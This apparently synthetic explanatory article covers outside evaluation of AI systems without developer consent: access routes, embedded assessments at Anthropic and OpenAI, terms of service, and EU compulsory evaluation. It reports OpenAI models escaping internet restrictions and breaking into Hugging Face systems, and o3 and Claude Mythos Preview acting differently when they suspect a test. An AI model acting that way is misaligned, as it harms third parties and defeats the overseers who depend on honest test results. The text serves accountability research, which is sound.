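# Evaluating AI systems without the developer's consent

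## What counts as evaluation without consent, and who does it

Unsolicited evaluation is the testing of an AI system by an outsider without the developer's invitation or agreement. The developer is the company that trained the model inside the system. The outsider may be a university group, a newspaper, a campaign organisation or a government office, and usually has only the access available to the public. In October 2026, the American nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good reported on 151,872 answers that seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, had given to common questions from voters (*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, 2026). A consultancy, Dewey Digital, did the work. Such a test requires accounts and a list of questions, but no cooperation from the companies.

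Outside evaluation can also be opt-in, meaning the developer agrees to it, usually under a contract that sets what the evaluator may see and publish. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that formal outside evaluations typically happen because a company volunteers or pays for them, and that the company controls the terms either way. Developers' own staff also test their models, and some regulators can compel a test whether or not the developer agrees.

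Ordinary use is harder to separate from evaluation. A customer who asks a chatbot for a polling date and gets a wrong one has only used the product. Use becomes evaluation when someone chooses the questions for a purpose, records the answers and makes a claim about the system that goes beyond a single answer. The line is still blurry. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report faults in AI systems, notes that many jailbreaks (prompts that get a system past its own restrictions) appear as posts on social media, and such a post can amount to a careful test despite its informal format.

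Ratings built from documents fall outside the definition because they can be made, and can embarrass a company, without anyone running its system. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood, distinguishes projects that produce new facts from those that analyse existing evidence. He counts two scorecards of AI companies as analysis: AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index.

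The literature has no settled name for testing without consent. The most common candidate, "third-party", is misleading because it can refer to testers the developer invited as well as those it didn't. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) explains that by auditing convention a third-party auditor is an independent body engaged specifically for the job, as when Facebook engaged the nonprofit Business for Social Responsibility in 2018 to assess its entry into Myanmar. By the same convention, the work of journalists, academics and campaigners is not an audit. Yet *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on European audit rules, reserves "third-party" for organisations with no contractual relationship to the developer. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), describes "adversarial"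 reviews, which researchers can carry out on public-facing systems without special access. That term fits better, though it implies a hostility that many testers don't feel.

### Access without agreement

Developers sell access to their systems to almost anyone who will pay, and they give much of it away. But agreeing to let people use a system is different from agreeing to let them evaluate it, and most disputes over unsolicited evaluation start from that difference.

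A consumer magazine can buy a toaster and test it in a laboratory without giving the maker any say. A hosted AI system stays on the servers that run it, so the tester pays for each answer under terms of service. The developer can watch the test as it happens, change the system partway through, or close the tester's account. NTIA lists legal claims among the risks to researchers, including claims for breach of contract and for circumventing terms of service, for instance by scraping (collecting data in bulk with a program).

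Developers have reason to be wary. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that someone who can only send a model prompts may still be able to work out its hidden characteristics, extract its training data, train an imitation of it or break its restrictions. A developer that receives ten thousand strange prompts from one account may struggle to tell whether they are part of a safety study or a theft. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading developers, describes outside assessment as something its member firms arrange "where appropriate", to confirm or add confidence to their own safety claims. On that view, a test's scope and security should be settled beforehand.

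Longpre and colleagues argue, however, that developers cannot identify every critical flaw themselves, particularly when people use a system in settings they did not anticipate. If they are right, evaluators whom the developer would not have thought to choose have some value for that very reason.

Some cases fall between opt-in and unsolicited evaluation. Several developers run programmes that give researchers free use of their models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines the published terms of the programmes that a set of African projects had relied on. All of them tie access to a project or a fixed amount of credit, after which the researcher must apply again, and none of the commercial ones discloses its rules on what researchers may publish. A developer that gives researchers credits has agreed to some kind of research, but whether it has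 agreed to a particular test depends on what the application said. A project can also change from opt-in to unsolicited as its questions change.

### What the tester actually touches

A test of "ChatGPT" or "Claude" may be a test of any of several things. A **model** is a very large set of trained numbers, called weights, that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone with powerful enough computers can run the model, while others keep them private. A **consumer product** is the app or website that ordinary people use, in which the developer adds instructions, search tools and filters to the model. The standing instructions are called the **system prompt**, which the model receives before the user's words and which the user normally never sees. An **API**, or application programming interface, lets software send prompts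 to a model, often without the consumer product's additions. Developers also revise their models, and each revision is a new **version**, sometimes under the same product name.

A **safeguard** is any measure that stops or limits harmful or wrong output, such as a model refusing a request, a filter blocking text, or a company suspending an account. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from a group of government institutes called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses the term somewhat more narrowly, to mean only technical interventions that prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions.

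These distinctions determine what a result means. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a fault they need to know the model, the version, the route of access and the user's location. Most reporting forms collect only the model's name. The name Claude alone covers several model families, versions and modes, which people reach through a website, an API or other firms' products. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR that Anthropic, Claude's developer, responded to the voter study by saying that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test had used its developer interface. The nonprofit answered that it had got comparable results on the web interface. The International Network warns that when another company hosts a model, it may serve a degraded copy, and that overall scores alone may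 not reveal this.

Uninvited testers of a closed model have only "black-box" access, which means they can choose inputs and see outputs but not what happens in between. An auditor with deeper access may also see the probabilities behind each output, some layers of the model's internal activity, or, with "white-box" access, all of it. Early in 2024, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* reported that every publicly known external audit of a leading system had been black-box, and warned that weak audits can lead people to trust a system more than they should.

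How much of a disadvantage black-box access is depends on what is being tested. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied the auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the target model it could see. Extra queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access did in estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people. Access to the internals was decisive in catching a developer who answers the auditor's query with the model's response to some other input. The targets in both tasks were small classifiers the researchers trained themselves, so the size of these effects may not carry over to a commercial chatbot. The pattern is still a problem for outside testers, because black-box testing was weakest when the developer was cheating.

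Evidence for an unsolicited evaluation can come from three sources. The most common is a public interface, as with the voter study's answers from seven services. A tester may instead use leaked or published outputs. For example, a reporter might obtain a batch of a company's chatbot conversations and count the dangerous replies. If neither source is available, a researcher can build a reconstruction of the system, such as by training a stand-in for a landlord's tenant-scoring program on public records and using it to estimate whom the real program would have turned down.

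### Who tests, and what they want

Raji and colleagues list regulators, academics, civil society groups, investigative journalists and specialised law firms among the outsiders who have exposed biased or harmful algorithms. These groups test systems differently because they have different aims.

Academics want a finding that other researchers will accept. Campaign groups want a company or a public body to change something, and sometimes get it. According to Raji and colleagues, the US government's regular trials of face recognition did not measure differences between demographic groups until 2019, after the Gender Shades audit by the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy organisation. Earlier trials had therefore not shown that systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Journalists want a story that matters to readers now. McQue,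 for example, published on the eve of the midterm elections.

Commercial testers such as Artificial Analysis, which ranks models after release, want to sell their comparisons. According to the essay *toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, its figures and those of the research group Epoch AI are not the ones people cite most. Rival companies test each other's models to show that their own are better. Government bodies want to know what a system could do to the public or the state. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has evaluated the models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, described a covert test of common AI platforms in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*.

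*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough count for one area of testing, which includes subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental cost. It covers 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 later sources. Outsiders alone produced 211 of the later sources, developers that tested rivals' models as well as their own produced 20, and developers writing only about their own models produced 17. On a scale from 0 to 3 for detail, the developers' reporting averaged 0.77 and the outsiders' 2.64.

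That gap overstates the outsiders' lead. The researchers found outside evaluations by searching for the subjects being scored, and kept only peer-reviewed work, apart from leaderboards and some papers that team members added. A developer's release report, by contrast, scored zero for every subject it left out. The scale also measures how fully a source describes its test, not whether the test was sound. Still, a gap this wide probably reflects a real difference. One developer's employee told the researchers that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us."

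Outside evaluations also have gaps. Outsiders focus mostly on American models and then on Chinese ones, which Reuel and colleagues attribute mainly to popularity. Outsiders also can't learn from querying a model what its developer paid the people who moderated its training data.

### Who has the means

Almost anyone on these lists can open an account, but far fewer can run a test at scale, repeat it on the next version and publish whatever it shows. Adan and colleagues describe that difference with a framework they call PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence. Power consists of design authority, which is control over what to test and how to score it, and infrastructure authority, which is control over the computers, data, money and model access. Access covers the terms on which an evaluator gets these resources and for how long. Adequacy is whether they suffice for the purpose.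 Independence is whether the evaluator can choose targets, publish, probe aggressively and continue without anyone's approval.

They applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. African teams led the design in eight but controlled the infrastructure in only two, and only those two reached high independence. Sunbird AI in Uganda studied speech recognition using about 20 hours of processor time, paid for by a foundation grant. South African universities built SAfriSenti, a collection of tweets in five languages, with their own computers, some paid cloud services and volunteer labellers. Both small projects worked with models that the teams had trained or adapted themselves, so no developer could withdraw the model being tested. The Uhura project controlled its own design but reached only partial independence, because it put translated questions to OpenAI's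 and Anthropic's models through their APIs and the companies could end its access.

Money explains only part of this. The same study classified the roles of ten members of the government network in its three published joint testing exercises. Singapore and Britain led and ran models in all three, while Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs. For the exercise on AI agents, Kenya wrote ten tasks on fraud and phishing, and Singapore ran them on its own platform. In that exercise, the automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

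The evidence for the framework is limited. It comes from public documents, which may understate what junior partners did, and Canada may have chosen its role. Adan and colleagues concede that the link between infrastructure and independence is partly true by definition, since they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Still, in these cases, control over a test's design never secured more than partial independence.

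Testers who work without an agreement have no contract through which the developer could restrict publication. They also face less of the pressure that *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes on assessors who need good relations with developers to keep their access to future models. But any dependence on the developer's servers remains. Buck writes that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer" for Redwood but wouldn't threaten its existence. Losing them could threaten the existence of a team that relies on a developer's free credits.

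Someone who has the means to test a system but no invitation must first decide whether to ask the developer for permission. A tester who goes ahead without asking has to read the terms of service, then the law that applies whatever the terms permit. The tester must then establish which system is producing the answers and design a test that can support the intended claim. Testers without live access must work from leaked or published outputs, or reconstruct the predictions of a system they cannot run. All testers then have to decide when to notify the developer, what to publish and how to correct mistakes. People can judge only from finished cases whether the practice makes developers more accountable or merely pulls their attention towards whatever outsiders can measure, and which norms testers and developers should hold each other to.

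## Choosing whether to ask the developer first

An uninvited tester can ask the developer for terms, go ahead without asking, or leave the question to a public authority with the legal power to demand access. The choice determines what the tester can see and how much of it the public can read.

| Route | What the tester can see | Who controls publication | Questions it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree terms with the developer | Whatever the contract allows, which can include unreleased models, logs, weights and staff | The tester, subject to the developer's rights to review, redact or delay | Whether internal safety measures work, and whether the developer's own test results hold up |
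| Test without asking | Inputs and outputs of released systems, plus the weights if the developer has published them | The tester, within the law | How a released system treats the people who use it |
| Rely on a public authority | Whatever the law lets the authority demand | The authority, under its confidentiality rules | Whether the developer is complying with the law |

### What an agreement lets a tester see

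Some facts about an AI developer can't be learned from its public products. In 2026, OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody could have found that risk by using ChatGPT. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), even invited testers would have missed it if they had seen only the final version of a model shortly before release, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which specialises in testing models for deception, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. An outsider can't see whether a company monitors every copy of a model its staff are running, or what it does when the monitoring raises an alarm.

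*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes to close this gap with **embedded assessments**, in which outside evaluators get roughly the access of an employee, usually while working in the developer's offices. The first took place in March 2026. One employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks rather than just answer questions). The METR employee found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about.

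METR and Redwood then spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Being on site helped, but they still could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

An agreement can also help testers deal with evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and to behave differently when it suspects a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that measured this effect in OpenAI's o3 by editing its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. When the researchers removed passages in which o3 speculated about being in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the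 rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A tester with black-box access can't make those edits, and so can't easily tell a well-behaved model from one that has recognised the test.

Reading the chain of thought doesn't fully solve the problem. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of its model Claude Mythos Preview, it found unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. Apollo concludes that evaluators must assume evaluation awareness materially affects every black-box result. Apollo has an interest in that conclusion, since it tests models for the leading developers and wants deeper access. Still, the o3 figures are hard to dismiss for tests of deception. They seem less worrying for simple factual tests. A tester can ask about polling hours in the same words a voter would use, and it is hard to see why a model would answer more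 accurately if it suspected a test.

Cooperation also reduces mistakes about what the tester tested. When a developer reports that its model falls just short of a dangerous level of ability, Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends that outsiders check the result by rerunning the same tests with the same prompts and scoring. That may require a near-identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, which the Forum admits is often difficult to achieve even with the developer's cooperation. An uninvited tester who gets a different score usually can't tell whether the developer was wrong or the two setups differed. In the voter study, an exchange of emails about configuration could have settled the dispute over Claude's safeguards before publication.

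Today's agreements still don't necessarily let an evaluator vouch for a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* sorts audits into four levels of assurance by how much the auditor has to take the company's word for. At the top level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper describes the lowest level as the peak of current practice and the upper two as not yet feasible.

Developers are reluctant to grant deep access partly for security reasons. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study from a British defence think tank with support from Google, lists seven kinds of risk that come with outside access, including theft of the model, stolen login details, and access that continues after the work ends. Because of such risks, the Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive only the minimum information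 they need. That is sensible when the questions are known, but it works badly for an evaluator who doesn't yet know what to look for. Charnock and colleagues would instead give evaluators what they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, and would control the risk by keeping sensitive material on site.

### The terms Anthropic and OpenAI set in 2026

Lighter agreements have existed for years. According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported outside tests of early model versions since the launch of GPT-4 and has let the testers use their own methods. The agreements of late 2026 go further, and enough of their terms are public to show what a tester gives up.

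Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that METR can publish its conclusions without a veto from the company. However, Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

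In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic used its redaction right to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore can't inspect much of what supports an important estimate. But the agreement didn't stop METR from saying publicly that a risk report Anthropic had issued in August understated the acceleration.

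In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, gets six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Its staff may use a handful of models, including at least one that is internal-only, and read the models' raw chains of thought. They may also examine selected tests, safety documents and a large number of transcripts.

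Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. It receives the report before release and can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. The complete report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

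That last restriction is serious. Access to unreleased models is among the best reasons to ask a developer for terms, and in this case the public will learn nothing directly about those models. A board committee will learn about them, which could still lead to changes inside the company. Transluce acknowledges that its access is not "employee-like".

OpenAI can also request delays. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, September 2026) describes the company's principles for outside assessors, which include time to fix findings before publication. The argument for a delay is good when the finding is a security hole that attackers could use. It is much weaker when the finding is that a safety test doesn't measure what the company says it measures, since publishing that gives attackers little help and a delay leaves customers relying on the test.

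Critics focused on how narrow the access was. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) seems right both to welcome the pilot, since nobody had forced OpenAI to run it, and to judge that it fell short of Altman's promise.

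Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats one term as essential: OpenAI's agreement that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. The pilot puts six people from Apollo at OpenAI for four months. By 4 December, Apollo was already using that right. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models might act against users or whether safeguards would catch them if they did. If Apollo couldn't explain such limits, a reader of its eventual report might mistake an inconclusive result for a reassuring one.

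A similar rule can make redactions less damaging. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators say whether any redaction matters to their conclusions. METR did this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that, except where noted, the companies had held back nothing important to the report's conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on that point, but not the four companies.

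### What testers keep by not asking

The most cited defence of uninvited testing comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested. The report credits outside evaluation with scale, diversity and independence. Thousands of people are willing to test AI systems, far more than any developer employs or hires. They differ from developers in background, location and profession, so they notice different faults. They also have no commercial or contractual ties that might soften their findings.

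The 2026 cases differ in scale. Six METR employees can look deeply into one company, while the voter study covered seven services at once. Any of the companies behind those services could have declined if asked. The Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for the developers, concedes part of the argument. It accepts in its report that people may discover the most dangerous attacks on a system only after release, when many different adversaries start probing it. It also says that an assessor who applies fresh methods, instead of checking the developer's own tests, may need only a representative version of the model and its existing documentation. A paying customer often has something close to that for a released model.

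Independence matters because a developer can use negotiations over access to influence an evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that companies usually grant non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what comes out. They can do this without censoring anything. For example, a study of voting advice is of little use after the election, so a company that takes four months to agree terms has in effect refused. A developer has no such influence over a tester who has no contract and no hope of future access.

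Asking has drawbacks even when the developer says no. It reveals what the tester plans to examine, and the company might then fix those particular answers or watch for the account that sends the questions. A tester who goes ahead after a refusal is probably also in a worse position in any later dispute than one who never asked, because the developer's objection is on record.

Testers who don't ask first are still not fully independent, because a developer can close their accounts or sue them. Bommasani and colleagues therefore favour a formal safe harbor for good-faith research. Uninvited testers also can't see a company's unpublished tests, so they may spend months rediscovering a fault that its staff wrote up before release.

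### When vendors choose whether to take part

Consent also affects comparisons between companies because it determines which products are included. Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, published two reports on legal software in 2025, and vendors could decline to take part in them or withdraw.

The February 2025 report from Vals compared AI tools with a control group of lawyers on seven tasks, such as summarising documents and extracting data from them. It covered products from Harvey, Thomson Reuters, vLex and Vecflow. LexisNexis, one of the two dominant suppliers of legal research in the United States, took part at first but then withdrew its tool from the published sections. Vendors also chose which tasks to enter, and Harvey came top in five of the six it chose.

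In October 2025 Vals published a report on legal research. Three smaller companies, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, took part, and Vals ran ChatGPT as a general-purpose comparison. All four products scored higher overall than the lawyers. Neither Thomson Reuters nor LexisNexis took part, so the report didn't cover the research tools that American lawyers were most likely to already have.

Vals still showed that certain named products could match or beat lawyers on some tasks when they were tested, and missing competitors don't weaken that finding. But the reports can't show how good legal AI is in general, or that the winner is the best product on the market. If vendors tend to leave when they expect a low score, the average score of those who remain will be too high. A vendor's absence doesn't prove that its product is weak, though, because the vendor may have objected to the method or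 been about to release a new version.

A tester can help readers judge how much refusals might have skewed the results by publishing the full list of invitations and refusals. Suppose a tester invites ten vendors, four accept, and all four beat the lawyers. If all ten had taken part, between four and ten would have beaten them. If the tester had invited only five, the number would be four or five. The four scores are much stronger evidence about the market in the second case, but a reader who sees only the scores can't tell which case applies. Where the products are on open sale, a tester can avoid the problem by buying them.

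### When a public authority can compel access

The European Union's AI Act contains the clearest power to compel an evaluation. Article 92 lets the European Commission, through its AI Office, evaluate a general-purpose model. It may do so if the information it has requested is not enough to assess whether the developer is meeting its obligations, or to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

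Under the article, the Commission can request access through an API or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and set a deadline. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and the AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer about the model's internal testing and safeguards. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk and can even restrict or withdraw the model, whereas no contract gives an embedded assessor comparable powers.

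Private testers, such as university groups, can't order an evaluation under the Act. Their findings may still reach the Commission through the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, whose formal alerts can prompt an evaluation. The Act's confidentiality rules protect trade secrets, so the public may see the Commission's conclusion but little of the evidence. The Act also excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. It is therefore uncertain how far the Commission can examine a developer's purely internal use of a model, which is where Charnock and colleagues think outside scrutiny is most urgent.

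Some rules require developers to accept an outside evaluator but let them choose which one. Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois law, SB 315, under which large developers must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must also have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models. Under such rules, a developer can still pick the evaluator it finds easiest to accept.

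### Models that outsiders cannot reach

Evaluators can test a model without asking the developer only if they can already access it. In April 2026 Anthropic, citing Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, limited the model to selected organisations so that they could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Outsiders could not open an account or pay for API access, so Epoch AI had to assess the model's abilities from public evidence.

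Anthropic had a serious reason for restricting access, and letting in any curious researcher would have defeated the purpose. But the restriction also let Anthropic decide who could check its claims. The selected partners used the model on Anthropic's terms and for their own security work, which is different from testing what the public might want to know. The figures on unspoken evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview came from Anthropic's own analysis, which no uninvited tester could repeat. Someone who wants to test a model like this has to get an invitation or persuade an authority to act.

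### Matching the question to the route

Whether to ask the developer first depends mainly on what evidence would settle the question. If the outputs a released system gives its users are enough, the tester should go ahead without asking. This covers tests of whether a system gives wrong polling dates, treats customers unequally or has safeguards that fail against ordinary users. It also covers comparisons between companies, because a refusal from one of them would distort the result.

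If the evidence lies in weights, logs, staff practices or unreleased models, the tester should ask the developer for access. Black-box results can't settle questions that depend on such evidence, and a tester shouldn't present them as if they could. But the terms of access matter more than getting access. The tester should be able to publish without a developer veto, agree in advance what kinds of information the developer may redact, and say publicly what access the developer refused and whether redactions affected the conclusions. A tester who can't get these terms should probably decline, because otherwise the developer could advertise an outside assessment that readers can't judge.

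If the developer refuses acceptable terms, or the question is whether it has broken the law, the matter should go to an authority that can compel access. Where no authority has that power, the tester has to rely on indirect evidence and make a more limited claim.

When a project needs more than one route, as many do, it is usually better to run the public test before the developer knows the questions and to ask for internal evidence afterwards. Without Anthropic's help, the voter study could measure how often Claude gave wrong answers, but researchers would need Anthropic's logs to find out whether a particular safeguard was running at the time.

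## Reading the terms of service

A tester who opens an account enters a contract with the developer, even without asking permission to test. Developers usually split that contract into several documents, including the terms of service, which are the legal agreement itself, and a usage policy, which lists what people may not do with the system. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains that breaching the policy also breaches the terms. The developer can then close the account or take legal action.

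The terms that apply depend on how the tester accesses the model. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January 2026, cover individuals who use ChatGPT, while a separate services agreement covers businesses and the API. Anthropic likewise has *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for the Claude app, dated 8 October 2025, and separate commercial terms for the API. The commercial terms date from 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to such documents.

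Each company also has a usage policy that applies on every route. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. ConductAtlas dates the current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* to 12 November 2026. The table below draws on these documents and on the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, which OpenAI has since updated.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
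| Automated extraction | No extracting output from ChatGPT by program; API customers may extract data only in ways the service permits | No scraping; no bots or scripts without an API key or explicit permission |
| Bypassing safeguards | No bypassing of safety measures; no "unsolicited safety testing" | No jailbreaking or other bypassing of guardrails without prior authorisation |
| Reverse engineering | Prohibited, including as a way to extract the model's protected reasoning | Prohibited |
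| Building competing models | No using outputs to train, or help train, a substitute for OpenAI's models | No building competing products; no training any AI model on outputs without prior authorisation |
| Multiple or false accounts | Accurate registration details required; no evading rate or usage limits | Accurate account details required; no multiple accounts to avoid detection or get round guardrails; no new account after a ban |
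| Publishing benchmarks | Evaluation and benchmarking allowed, within the rules on training; the API agreement restricts public use of OpenAI's name | No benchmark clause in the usage policy; the consumer terms bar conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to "reputational harms" |

### How the rules affect an evaluation

OpenAI's usage policies prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" but don't define it. The same document permits "model evaluation and benchmarking", in a passage about training rival models. This most likely means that users may compare how accurate models are but may not probe them for dangerous behaviour. Under that reading, it is unclear whether many studies are allowed. The voter study measured accuracy, but a wrong polling date can keep someone from voting, so OpenAI could plausibly put it in either category. The company can grant exceptions to specific partners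 case by case, but an evaluation done under such an exception is no longer unsolicited.

Anthropic's main restriction is that users may not intentionally bypass guardrails without authorisation, and its policy gives "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs" as an example. Asking ordinary questions and recording wrong answers is probably safe, but asking for bomb-making instructions may not be, even if the tester uses no trick and Claude refuses. In the same policy, Anthropic asks users to report inaccurate, biased or harmful outputs, though it restricts one of the main ways of finding such faults.

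Both companies forbid ordinary users to collect answers from their apps with a script, which pushes large studies towards the API. Collecting the voter study's 151,872 answers by hand would take about 2,500 hours at a minute each. But Anthropic objected to that study's use of the API, so a tester can follow the terms and still get results that the company calls unrepresentative. The best compromise is probably to run every question through the API and have people check a random sample in the app. A sample of 400 answers would take less than seven hours to collect and would estimate the app's error rate to within about five percentage points.

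The clauses on training can restrict evaluators who don't intend to compete with anyone. Testers often train a small model to score answers, because people are too slow to read them all. OpenAI's ban covers only models meant as alternatives to its own. Anthropic's covers any AI model, so a scorer trained on Claude's answers would need authorisation. Publishing the full set of answers creates a related problem, since a rival could train on them. Anthropic's API terms, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, forbid customers to support anyone else's attempt to build a competing product. Publishing answers so that others can check a study doesn't obviously count as such support, but a tester would be wise to attach a notice that prohibits training.

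OpenAI's November update also affects evaluations that rely on volunteers. Anyone who runs a service that gives other people direct access to OpenAI's models now needs the company's approval first. A website where visitors chat with several models and vote for the best answer seems to fall under that rule.

Neither company flatly forbids publishing results, but both have clauses they could use against a publication. OpenAI's services agreement bars each party from putting the other's name on its website or in its media without written permission. The heading "No Publicity" suggests that OpenAI wanted to stop customers from implying an endorsement, but read literally, the clause could cover a university's web page about faults in ChatGPT. Anthropic's ban on conduct that exposes it to reputational harm is similarly broad, since almost any critical finding could do that. A court might well read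 both clauses narrowly, but the developer can close a tester's account long before any court is involved.

### Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta

In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. All five prohibited abuse of the platform, which often included breaching guardrails and getting around bans. Davidson and colleagues conclude that independent red-teaming, meaning attacks on a system to find its weaknesses, would break these rules despite its value to the public.

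The five companies' terms differed more in how detailed they were. Anthropic's were the most extensive, followed by OpenAI's. DeepSeek had a short, loosely organised list. Google had terms for the Gemini API, wider API terms and a general policy on generative AI, and the researchers found it hard to tell which applied to what. Short or scattered terms give a tester fewer explicit rules to break but leave more to the company's interpretation. Testers may also have to settle disputes far from where they live, since xAI's terms sent disputes to Texas and DeepSeek's to Hangzhou.

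Meta has published the weights of some of its models. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers favoured its Llama models partly because they could test them on their own computers, without an account that Meta could close. Under the Llama 2 licence, however, Meta could still end a user's rights if the model's outputs became part of intellectual property litigation. Someone who sued after finding that Llama 2 reproduced their book could therefore lose the right to run the model.

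### Tests run through a cloud host

Testers often reach a model through a cloud company that also serves other developers' models. The cloud company's contract then applies in addition to the developer's. Anthropic's usage policy, for example, expressly covers customers who use Claude through cloud providers.

Cloud contracts may also contain rules on benchmarks. Past versions of the terms at Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud allowed customers to publish benchmark results if they included everything needed to replicate the test. Hosts revise these terms, so a tester should look for such a clause in the version in force when the study begins. Whether the clause applies also depends on how the host defines its services, because one written for databases may not cover another company's model.

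Where such a clause does apply, a study has to publish its prompts, settings, model version and scoring method, which readers need anyway. But testers sometimes have a good reason to withhold something. Many evaluators keep their questions secret so that developers can't train on them and inflate the next score. A study of dangerous requests may contain prompts that nobody should circulate, and one built on real conversations may contain private details. In these cases, publishing only the score would breach the contract with the host, while publishing everything would spoil the test or harm someone. The tester could use the developer's own API instead, or write a separate set of questions for publication and report results from the host only for that set.

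### What a breach can cost

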